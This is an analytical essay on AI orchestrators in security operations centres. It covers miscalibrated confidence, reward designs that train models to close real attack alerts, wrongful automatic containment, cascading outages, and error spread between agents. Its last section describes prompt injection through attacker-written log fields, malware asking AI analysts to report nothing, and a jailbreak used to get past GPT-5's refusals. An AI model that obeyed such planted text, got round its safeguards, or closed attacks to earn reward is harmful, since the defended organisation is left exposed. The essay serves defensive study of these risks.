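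The hardest input to estimate is *p*. Language models can give a confidence figure, but it's often a poor estimate of the probability. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Google's small model Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25, and its larger Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Small models that Canale trained for the task gave 90% confidence for every answer, because all their training examples did. With *p* always at 90%, the formula would isolate both the laptop and the payment server.

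Training can also build in a threshold that nobody chose. Canale used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns points for its answers, to train a model that sorts alerts. The model earned +1 for closing a harmless alert and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned +0.5 if it was an attack and 0 if it was harmless. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and sending it on earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%, a threshold few security managers would knowingly choose.

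Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale treats the 40% incentive as a plausible but unproven explanation. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large moved the break-even point to about 15%, but the change clearly helped in only one of two runs.

### OpenSec: the right target and others besides

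*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models from late 2025 the power to contain a simulated attack. Each episode is one incident of up to 15 steps. The attacker, played by another language model, sends a phishing e-mail, uses the stolen password, moves to a second machine, opens data and tries to send it out. It can choose between routes but cannot leave this sequence. It keeps advancing while the defender investigates, unless the defender contains it.

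The defending model can search logs and open e-mails and alerts. It can also isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. Some of the evidence contains text planted to mislead it. The containment score depends only on the commands the model executed, so claiming a correct response in the report does not raise it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence on the target | Average step of first containment | Score |
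|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

The second column gives the share of whole incidents in which the model acted against at least one wrong target. Barnes calls this a false positive rate, but it isn't comparable with the 1% in the base-rate example. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but then also contained other targets, with a little over four wrongful actions for every ten correct ones.

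Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, and Barnes describes it as partly calibrated, but most of its advantage seems to come from acting in fewer incidents rather than from acting more precisely. Each model had 40 episodes. Sonnet acted in 25 and did something wrongful in 18 of those, or 72%. The corresponding rates were 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. The 15 incidents in which Sonnet contained nothing were all real attacks, and each counts as missed because it was left uncontained.

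This is not visible in the score either. Sonnet has the lowest score despite having the fewest episodes with a wrongful action. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrongful one loses 0.5. If *C* is 0.5 and *D* is 1, the threshold for acting is one third, ignoring a penalty of 0.1 per step. Losses for wrongful actions are capped in each category of action, so a model that has reached the cap loses nothing for further wrongful actions in that category. Missed attacks carry no penalty. Barnes deliberately left that penalty for a later stage of training and warns that the score alone is not a sufficient basis for deployment.

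Barnes also trained a small model on these rewards. The model carried out a correct containment in 47.5% of episodes and a wrongful one in 70%.

OpenSec also covers only one narrow kind of attack, with few scenarios. The paper lists 20 evaluation scenarios at the standard difficulty but reports tests on 40, so it is unclear how many were used. If each model was tested on the same 20 twice, the results cover half as many different scenarios as they appear to. The paper has no results from human analysts for comparison. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. However, Barnes noticed during development that models were less willing to contain anything when the evidence looked unrealistic, so a less realistic test might have understated the problem.

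OpenSec's most important limit is that none of its episodes is described as free of attack, so it can't show how a model handles a false alarm, such as an alert about an employee who really is on a business trip. Nearly all alerts in an actual security operations center (SOC) are false alarms.

### Attacks closed as harmless

Canale's simulation mixes 26 types of attack with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. It imitates, at a small scale, the infrastructure that Google has described in public papers. It has 200 people with 343 devices, and 23 services on 166 machines, which together produce about 415,000 log events a day.

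Ordinary detectors look for suspicious events, and a "fusion" stage combines weak signals about the same person or machine into alerts. A language model then assesses each alert using up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. If the model labels the alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 70%, the alert closes.

In the main test, 73 attacks began during the day and a half that counted toward the results. The fusion stage raised an alert for 39 of them and missed the other 34, which therefore never reached the models. Flash-lite then closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), so only 22 and 27 of the 73 attacks, respectively, reached an analyst. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to about 3, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as a 90% cut without mentioning the missed attacks.

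A company should count lost attacks rather than closed alerts. One attack can set off several alerts, and analysts can still see it as long as one of them remains open. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, or 53%, but lost 44% of the attacks. A rate per alert can overstate or understate the share of attacks lost, depending on which alerts the model closes.

The models often had the right log lines but judged them harmless. On real attacks, more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack. No answer cited an event that was missing from the logs, so invented evidence doesn't explain the missed attacks. Flash-lite kept 30% of all attacks with background information and 21% without it. When Canale let flash-lite look up further evidence by itself, it kept 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

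*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines models' searches to find out why the models close real attacks. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one alert at a time, and it had to search the SIEM for evidence. They tried five common ways of organising its work, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations with a majority vote. Even the best closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

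Empty searches were a large part of the problem. With one method, in which each search builds on the last, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. But harmless alerts are so common that closing after an empty search can look sound. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

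The researchers then built a system, AIDA, that divides the work among three copies of the model. The first investigates and commits to a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third decides, and may close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the five earlier methods. Tsegai and colleagues insist on reading these two figures together, since a system that closed every alert would send analysts no work while missing every attack.

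AIDA is a large improvement, but attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this test. AIDA detected 97% of attacks and, based on the published figures, flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (1.2%), which is close to the performance of the hypothetical orchestrator. If only 10 in 10,000 alerts were attacks, AIDA would find 9.7 of them on average and also flag about 117 harmless alerts, so roughly one flag in 13 would be correct, compared with 95% of flags in the test. One in 13 is tolerable if an analyst reviews each flag, as the researchers intend, but it would be much harder to accept if each flag isolated a computer.

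The 3.1% also covers few kinds of attack. Two types of web-server scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts from another type of scan, and one of the two in which an intruder gained administrator rights. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but a SOC cares more about the intruder than about the scans.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tests the longer investigation that follows a serious-looking alert. It contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as whether somebody scanned the network and from which address. The best of 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered an average of 81.7% of an incident's questions correctly, but answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and fully solved 5. Failures often carried over from one question to the next, because a model that could not extract a malicious file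 from the network traffic could not analyse it either. An orchestrator that gets most of an investigation right may therefore still isolate the wrong machine or leave one infected.

GPT-5 also raised policy-violation errors on some of the material, and to finish the test the researchers had to use a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules. A SOC could hardly rely on jailbreaks, and an orchestrator that refuses to examine malware leaves the attack uncontained.

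These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had improved quickly. For comparison, GPT-4o fully solved 3 incidents and averaged 57.9%. Gemini 4 in Canale's test is newer. It did a different task, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it lost 12 of 39 attacks, which suggests that newer models still have the problem.

### Speed and the cost of automatic response

Canale also fed the model's verdicts on the 73 attacks into a simulated response. When a person reviewed every alert, the response contained 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes and took 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic policy, a "malicious" verdict with at least 80% stated confidence isolated the target at once, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and a person reviewed the rest. This policy contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes and took 6 reviews a day. Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 hit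 harmless look-alikes, such as an engineer handling an outage.

Automation was therefore about 20 minutes faster but contained only 53% as many attacks (17/32). If we ignore wrongful actions and analysts' salaries, automation prevents more damage only if a 20-minute delay allows at least 47% of the damage that containment would have prevented. That may be true of ransomware that is already encrypting files, but it's less likely for an intruder who spends days looking around.

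The simulator drew the review times from a distribution based on working hours, and no real analyst took part, so the figure of 32 doesn't measure how well people judge alerts.

A stricter policy that required 95% confidence reduced automatic actions from 16 to 14 a day and wrongful ones from 2 to 1.3. The wrongful share fell only from about one in eight to one in eleven, which again suggests that the stated confidence carries little information.

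The high attack rate also makes these results look better than they would in a real company. The simulated company of 200 people suffers 49 attacks a day, which Canale says is far more than a real one would see. If it suffered one a month, and harmless look-alikes stayed as common, there would be almost no correct actions but still two wrongful ones a day, or about 60 wrongful isolations a month.

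Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake does little harm. The test also combines permission to isolate on a "malicious" verdict with permission to close alerts on a "benign" one. A company could allow automatic isolation, which provides the speed, and still have a person check the closures. It would lose much of the saving in analysts' time, but most of the missed attacks in these experiments come from closing alerts.

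### Who decides what was an attack

Calculating any of these error rates requires knowing the right answer. In a simulation this is mostly easy, because the program that generates the attacks can label every event. The count still depends on scoring conventions. In Canale's main test, for example, 8 of the 49 false positives involve a genuine attack that did not count because it had started before the scored period.

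When a test uses recorded logs, its labels depend on how alerts are matched to known attacks. Tsegai and colleagues counted an alert as an attack if it matched a list of known attack events, and as harmless if it didn't. An alert from an attack event missing from the list would therefore have been labelled harmless. They also found three attack alerts whose log lines were identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three, and an analyst reading only those lines could not have told them from the harmless ones either.

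*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* labels its triage alerts in a similar way, by comparing addresses, ports and times with a list of malicious connections. For the 25 incidents, the researchers took the answers from published solutions and checked them against the files. They also surveyed 14 security professionals and researchers, who rated the wording of sample questions and the attack categories. The survey did not ask them to judge alerts independently, so it does not measure how often experts would disagree.

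In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) used half an hour of logs from outside a known attack and assumed that everything in them was harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a recorded experiment, but on a company's live network it would mean treating any undiscovered intruder's activity as harmless.

A live SOC has no definitive record of which alerts were real attacks. Its best record is usually what analysts decided at the time, and small errors in that record can ruin a measurement. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 10 attacks, if analysts wrongly recorded one harmless alert in 200 as an attack, the record would show about 60 attacks, 50 of which never happened. A perfect orchestrator would then appear to miss five out of six attacks. It is harder to notice when analysts close a real attack as harmless, because an orchestrator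 that makes the same mistake appears to be correct.

When two experienced analysts disagree about an alert, they may disagree about a fact, such as whether the employee or a thief logged in at 03:00. Studying the alert further probably won't settle this, but phoning the employee or examining the laptop might. Tsegai and colleagues similarly note that some events stay ambiguous until someone consults the organisation's own information, such as approved maintenance work. People who haven't seen the orchestrator's verdict should determine the right answer, using evidence of this kind wherever possible. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed already worried about coworkers relying too heavily on the model's output.

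Other disagreements are about rules. Suppose an employee who is about to leave the company copies the customer list to a private drive. The analysts may agree on everything that happened and still disagree on whether it was an attack. Forensic examination can't settle that, so the company has to decide, ideally in writing and before the test, since a vendor has an interest in the answer.

Some cases will stay undecided. Dropping them from the test would probably remove the hardest ones, which an orchestrator will still meet in use. Eilertsen and colleagues let their system answer "uncertain", and a test's answer key can have the same category. If an orchestrator disables 500 accounts, of which one was clearly harmless and four remain in dispute, its rate of wrongful actions lies between 0.2% and 1%. The company should plan for the higher figure until someone resolves the four disputed cases.

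## How an error passes from one tool to the next

So far each wrongful action and each missed attack has counted as a separate event. But the tools in a SOC feed one another, so one mistake can set off a string of wrongful actions or hide an attack from several tools at once. It can spread by four routes:

1. A tool produces a wrong output, and the next tool accepts it as input.
2. Several parts share one fault and fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.
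3. Two automated controllers undo each other's commands, or race to change the same thing.
4. An action changes the data that later decisions rest on, which creates a feedback loop.

Four large outages between 2010 and 2025 spread by these routes. Conventional software, not an AI orchestrator, caused each of them, mostly by carrying out the instructions it received. They are still relevant because that software could change thousands of machines without human approval, as an orchestrator with operational authority could, and because engineers later worked out how each failure spread.

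### A wrong output that the next tool accepts

Suppose the employee in the 03:00 example really is travelling, and the EDR misidentifies the host's conference software as a program that thieves use to control computers remotely. The EDR reports a "possible remote-control tool, low confidence". A language model then summarises the night's evidence but omits "possible" and "low confidence". The orchestrator receives a report that a remote-control tool is running on the laptop, infers that a thief is using it, and orders the firewall to block the domain. The firewall checks that the domain is correctly written, as its contract requires, and blocks it for the whole company. At nine o'clock, thirty colleagues cannot join the conference online.

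The EDR's mistake was small and came with a warning. It grew because each later step treated the previous one's output as settled.

An error in McAfee's antivirus update of 21 April 2010 spread in much the same way. Antivirus software compares files with a list of virus descriptions and relies on the vendor to get that list right. In the new list, number 5958, the description of the virus W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, which Windows needs to run background services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus program blocked and quarantined svchost.exe, and the computer shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) called the result a denial-of-service condition, a term that security staff normally use for the effect of an attack.

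Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites US reports of one multinational where 50,000 PCs kept rebooting. ITBusiness.ca reported that the affected computers also lost their network connections, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Some could not use USB devices either, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. McAfee soon published a corrected list, but computers without a network connection could not download it.

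In eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, McAfee says that the update passed quality testing. According to 404 Tech Support's (2010) account of a question-and-answer session with McAfee's chief executive, an engineer had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard one. This hid the problem on Service Pack 3. ITBusiness.ca quotes a Gartner analyst who put that version's share of the enterprise market at about half. McAfee's testing had therefore left out one of the most common set-ups among its customers, and including it would have exposed the error. A fixed rule against quarantining files that Windows can't run without would also have prevented the damage, whatever the list contained.

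The internet company Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025, which it called its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare traced it to a change in database permissions that made a query return duplicate rows. The query supplied a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to distinguish automated visitors from people. With the duplicates, the file exceeded the 200-feature limit in the software that handles customers' traffic. That software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it across its network without first checking its size, and the receiving software could not fall back on the previous version. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic.

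Some customers were on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash. Instead, it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked people. Their blocking rules worked as written. An orchestrator would probably fail more like this than by crashing. Cloudflare later planned to check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as it checks user input.

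### One fault in many parts

Now suppose that the employee is at home at 03:00, connected through a mobile phone. The SIEM and the identity system both look up locations in the same purchased list of internet addresses, which wrongly places this mobile network abroad. The SIEM raises an alert about a foreign login, and the identity system finds that the employee has never signed in from that country. The orchestrator treats this as agreement between two tools, but both have read the same wrong entry, so multiplying their separate error rates would greatly underestimate the chance of this mistake. By mid-morning, every other employee who uses that mobile network has triggered the same two findings.

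Every tool's output passes through the language model, so if the model mistakes UTC times for local times, it will make that error with data from the firewall, the EDR and the identity system. Having a second copy of the model review the verdict may not help, because the copy may make the same mistake.

CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024 shows how a fault can also extend to the checks meant to catch it. CrowdStrike makes an EDR product whose software on each computer, the sensor, receives frequent files of new detection criteria. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

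1. In February 2024, the company added a new type of detection to the sensor. A definitions file stated that this type used 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Tests and the first few releases had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning a criterion that accepts anything. The sensor therefore never needed the missing value, and nobody noticed the mismatch.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a real criterion in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file first, but it relied on the definitions file and expected 21 inputs.
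4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it.

Engineers wrote the criteria in a tool that used the same definitions file as the checking program, so the two agreed but were both wrong about the sensor. Two copies of a language model could also agree and both be wrong if they read the same incomplete summary.

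TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers went into reboot loops. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were online again. CrowdStrike says that it had tested the 21st field only with a wildcard, that the sensor did not check that a value existed before reading it, and that the file did not go to a small group of computers first.

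The sensor was also certified. CrowdStrike puts each new release through Microsoft's Windows hardware certification programme, with the detection files current at the time. The July file came later, and CrowdStrike classes such files as configuration data rather than code. So the certificate could be accurate without covering the file that crashed the computers. A vendor can also change an orchestrator's standing instructions, which are text, without changing the program, and a certificate for the program would not cover that change.

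CrowdStrike now releases detection files in stages and watches each group of computers for crashes and sudden increases in false detections. Vendors could introduce new orchestrator instructions the same way. But they would need to count wrongful actions in the first group before moving to the next, which takes longer than counting crashes.

### Controllers that undo or race each other

The identity system in the 03:00 example might take its staff list from the personnel database and, every hour on the hour, enable the account of everyone still employed. Suppose a thief really has stolen the password. The orchestrator disables the account at 03:05. At 04:00 the staff update enables it again, the thief signs in, and the orchestrator takes five minutes to detect this and disable the account. By 09:00 the two programs have changed the account twelve times, and the thief has had five minutes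 of access in almost every hour. Both programs followed their rules, but nobody had decided which one should take priority.

A delayed command can cause a different kind of conflict. Suppose instead that the employee is travelling. The orchestrator checks her account at 03:04 and sends an order to disable it, but the identity system is busy, so the order waits. At 03:20 she phones the help desk and proves who she is, and the help desk marks the account as safe. The old order takes effect at 03:21 and locks her out, based on a check that is now out of date.

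A stale check took down DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's summary of the event describes two kinds of program that maintain the service's internet addresses in northern Virginia. One writes plans, which list the addresses to use. The other, called an enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent enactors in case one fails. Before starting, each enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force.

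That night, one enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another enactor applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was out of date. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now in force, and that removed all addresses for the service. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

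DynamoDB was unavailable for almost three hours, and because other AWS services depend on it, some customers had trouble starting new virtual servers in the region until the following afternoon. The system did not compare the plans a second time at the moment of writing, and it had no rule against deleting a plan in use. The outage also could not have happened without at least two enactors, which AWS had installed to make the system more resilient. A company that runs a second orchestrator as a backup could create the same kind of race condition.

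Conflicts are harder to resolve when the controllers belong to different organisations, for instance when a company hires an outside SOC that brings its own orchestrator. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every AI agent from those in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. No single organisation can change all of a shared system, so the company could switch off its own staff update but would have to persuade the outside SOC to change the orchestrator.

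### Actions that change the evidence

After isolating a laptop, the orchestrator checks whether the suspicious activity has stopped. It always has, because the EDR has cut every connection except its own. Data-stealing malware and harmless conference software both stop communicating without a network connection. If the probability of an attack was 60% before the isolation, the lack of traffic afterwards is no reason to raise it. But an orchestrator that treats the lack of traffic as confirmation of an attack will record a mistaken isolation as a success.

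That record may influence later cases. If the orchestrator looks up similar incidents, the next employee who signs in from the same conference will match a "confirmed" attack involving the same country and domain. The orchestrator will need less additional evidence to act against her, and a third employee will match two "confirmed" attacks.

Wrongly locking someone out can also produce suspicious events that seem to justify the lockout. If the traveller's phone tries to fetch her e-mail every five minutes with a disabled account, it generates 72 failed logins in six hours, which the SIEM may report as password guessing. If she borrows a colleague's laptop, her account appears on a second machine, as it would if an intruder were spreading through the network.

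Missed attacks can cause a similar loop. If the orchestrator closes the alerts for a thief's first few foreign logins as business travel, the SIEM may add those logins to its baseline and may raise no alert for later ones.

AWS ran into a feedback loop while it was recovering from the DynamoDB failure. Its load balancers spread traffic over many servers and stop using any that fail a health check. Some new, healthy servers failed the check because they had not yet received their network settings. The load balancers removed them and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system and made its results less reliable, which delayed more checks and led to more removals. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal, and connections improved.

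### From these outages to an orchestrator

In each outage, software trusted something that came from inside its own organisation or from its vendor. Other tools would trust an orchestrator in the same way, because its commands arrive with valid credentials and in the correct format. Several of the outages also blocked their own repair. McAfee's customers lost the network connection they needed to get the corrected list, and AWS's automation could not apply a new plan. An orchestrator that locked out the administrators would similarly obstruct repair.

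The biggest difference is how soon people would notice. Millions of crashed computers are hard to overlook, and engineers could trace the crash to the faulty field from the record it left. CrowdStrike had written a patch for the underlying mismatch in its build software by the end of the day. When a language model misreads evidence, it can still issue a well-formed command and write a plausible report. It may also give a different answer when an engineer repeats the case.

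Suppose a vendor changes the standing instructions of an orchestrator that 2,000 companies use, and each company then has one more wrongful lockout a day. In total, 2,000 more people a day can't work, but each company sees only one more help desk call. The pattern would show only in the vendor's combined figures, if the vendor collects them.

### How language models pass errors to each other

Many orchestrators divide the work among several language-model agents. For example, one agent might summarise the evidence while others investigate and decide. Later agents might correct earlier errors or make them worse. Researchers have started to measure this, mostly with general-knowledge questions.

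*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and used reference facts and a judging model to score them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for unsupported or false content. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the later answers contained fewer hallucinations.

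This is what happened to the claims from one answer to the next:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Preserved as a hallucination | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Correction was thus much more common than amplification, but some of the improvement came from omitting claims, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Omitting a claim does little harm in an answer about photosynthesis, but in a SOC that claim might report the one log line that connects the laptop to the attacker's domain.

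The order of the models also explains part of the result. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always answered third, so the score might have fallen because LLaMA did better at the task. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 going first and 0.33 or 0.34 going last. The earlier answers therefore seem to help, but less than the headline figures suggest.

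The nearest result from security work is less encouraging. When Tsegai and colleagues had a model review its own verdicts on alerts, it changed far more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. One plausible reason is that a model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it can't have learned there whether a particular employee flew to a conference last night. To check the summary, an agent would have to query the tools again, not just rewrite it. In the comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain (0.815 against 0.769), although it had a higher hallucination score.

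The number of agents that receive an error also affects accuracy. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents, including simple chains, debates and votes, on questions that require facts from several documents. They ran each question once unchanged and once with an error they had added. Accuracy fell by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points on average when a single agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received the same error.

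These figures fit the distinction between one tool's wrong output and a common-cause failure. Agents with the correct information can outvote one without it, but not if they all share the same error. AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' three-copy system, gives its second copy the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning. This should protect against a bad inference by the first copy, but not against a log entry that is missing for both.

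A stronger model did not solve the problem. The largest of the three Qwen models that Yu and colleagues used was the most accurate on unaltered questions, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all agents received the error. The way the agents were connected also made a large difference. With the oldest model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

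The researchers also developed a method, REPA, to predict how strongly an arrangement of agents will respond to an error. They measure how much of an error each agent takes in and how much it passes on. REPA multiplies these figures along each path from the error to the final answer, then adds the results. In a simplified example, a summarising agent passes on 50% of an error and a deciding agent passes on 80% of any error it reads. An error in the log then reaches the verdict at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of its original size. If the deciding agent reads the log as well as the summary, the direct path adds another 80%, for a total of 120%. Access to the raw log therefore triples the effect of the error in this example, though it may be useful for other reasons. The real model uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another.

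REPA was good at ranking sensitivity. The correlation between the predicted and measured order was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignored the agents in between. REPA was much less good at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 150 questions in each of ten subject areas, on which the rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A company could use such a method to choose the less fragile of two designs, but not to work out how many accounts the orchestrator will wrongly disable. The researchers warn that the scores are not probabilities of failure.

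REPA might be more useful after something has gone wrong. In an exploratory test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the messages. REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at changes in each agent individually.

But finding the problem doesn't restore the lost evidence. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested the model GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on consumers' complaints to a US financial regulator. Each case came in four versions: one intact, one condensed so that details were lost, one with parts missing, and one with contradictory information added. One stage made a decision, a second audited it, and a third handled the escalation.

 

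Each case came in four versions: one intact, one condensed in a way that lost details, one with parts missing, and one with contradictory information added. One stage made a decision, a second audited it, and a third handled the escalation.

The audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 of its correctly formatted answers on damaged evidence, although six of those answers also gave false assurance. The escalation stage recovered in none of its 112 correctly formatted answers. The share of answers with the correct format rose from 42–52% with intact evidence to 53–88% with damaged evidence. A check of format alone would therefore have rated the pipeline as healthier when its evidence was damaged.

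The finding of zero recoveries calls for some caution because Rahman ran the experiment once, with one model, and took the outcomes from the model's own answers. An answer counted as successful only if it gave a positive judgement of validity, so some of the "failures" may be cases where the model was right not to give one because the evidence was damaged. Even with intact evidence, only 17 of the 60 cases succeeded at all three stages. Rahman also notes that a pipeline with a different retrieval mechanism or human review might recover. For an orchestrator, this would mean querying the EDR again or phoning the employee after the audit finds a gap.

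In all three experiments, the text stays the same whatever the models answer. No model could change the next log entry by isolating a laptop, and none competed with another controller. The results are therefore relevant to wrong inputs and shared faults, but they can't show how often feedback loops or races would occur in a SOC.

Security work also gives slower feedback than many other tasks. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle where nobody can verify the result immediately. An orchestrator faces both situations in the same incident. It can confirm within seconds that the identity system has disabled an account, but it may take until morning to learn whether the employee was a victim, a traveller or neither. By then, the orchestrator may have based a dozen other decisions on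 its first answer.

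## When the attacker writes the evidence

The errors described so far were accidents, such as the address list placing the employee's mobile network abroad. But a SOC also faces attackers, who write part of what the orchestrator reads and could use it to cause errors that benefit them.

### What attackers can put in a log

Attacker-controlled evidence consists of log fields, e-mails and file contents whose text an attacker can choose. For example, a company's web portal records the user name typed at each sign-in attempt, even if no such user exists. A web server records the address a visitor requests and the "user agent", a line that normally identifies the browser but that the visitor can set to any text. Mail servers record subject lines, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools record file names.

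Security tools deliberately record text that attackers write, because it can be evidence of an attack. An attack on a web database often consists of a strange web address, so a SOC that discarded strange addresses would discard evidence of the attack. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that text planted in a web page reaches a model only if somebody later retrieves the page, whereas an attacker can put text in a log with a single request to a public server. The same request can carry both the break-in attempt and the words meant to conceal it.

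An attacker's text can reach an AI agent even when the request containing it is blocked, because the log also records blocked requests. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes a demonstration at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. Cloudflare's software correctly blocked a request, but the request's text stayed in a log that an AI agent later reviewed. In this and similar demonstrations, all laboratory tests, such text led agents towards unauthorised repairs.

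Some log fields are harder to forge than others. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, separate the fields that a cloud provider determines itself, such as the credential used, from those that the visitor supplies, such as the names of stored files. Their system uses only the provider's fields to decide which events belong together. It doesn't yet keep the visitor's text separate from the model's instructions, which they consider necessary before it is used in production. An attacker can influence even the provider's fields to some extent. For example, someone who has stolen an employee's credential can rent a server in that employee's home city, and the log will correctly record an address there.

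### Prompt injection through logs

A language model receives its standing instructions and the log entries as one long text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as untrusted content entering that text and overriding or subverting the intended instructions. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants the content in material the model later reads, such as a log, rather than sending it to the model directly.

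Planted text can contain an order, such as an instruction to treat the entry as harmless, perhaps with a false claim that the order comes from the SOC's administrator. Or it can contain false evidence, such as an error message with a plausible but wrong explanation. A model that never follows orders found in logs could still base its decision on that explanation. False evidence is also harder to filter out, because logs are full of genuine explanations.

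Attackers have started to plant instructions for AI tools in the evidence those tools examine. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference, Nakajima (2026) cites a malware sample containing a request for an AI analyst to report that it found no malware. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw, since fixed, in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to its users. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could plant a malicious prompt in the target organisation's log files by sending it a crafted request. LevelBlue tested planted text in Windows event logs and reported the problem to Microsoft, which decided it did not meet the threshold for an immediate fix.

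### Hiding an attack and provoking a response

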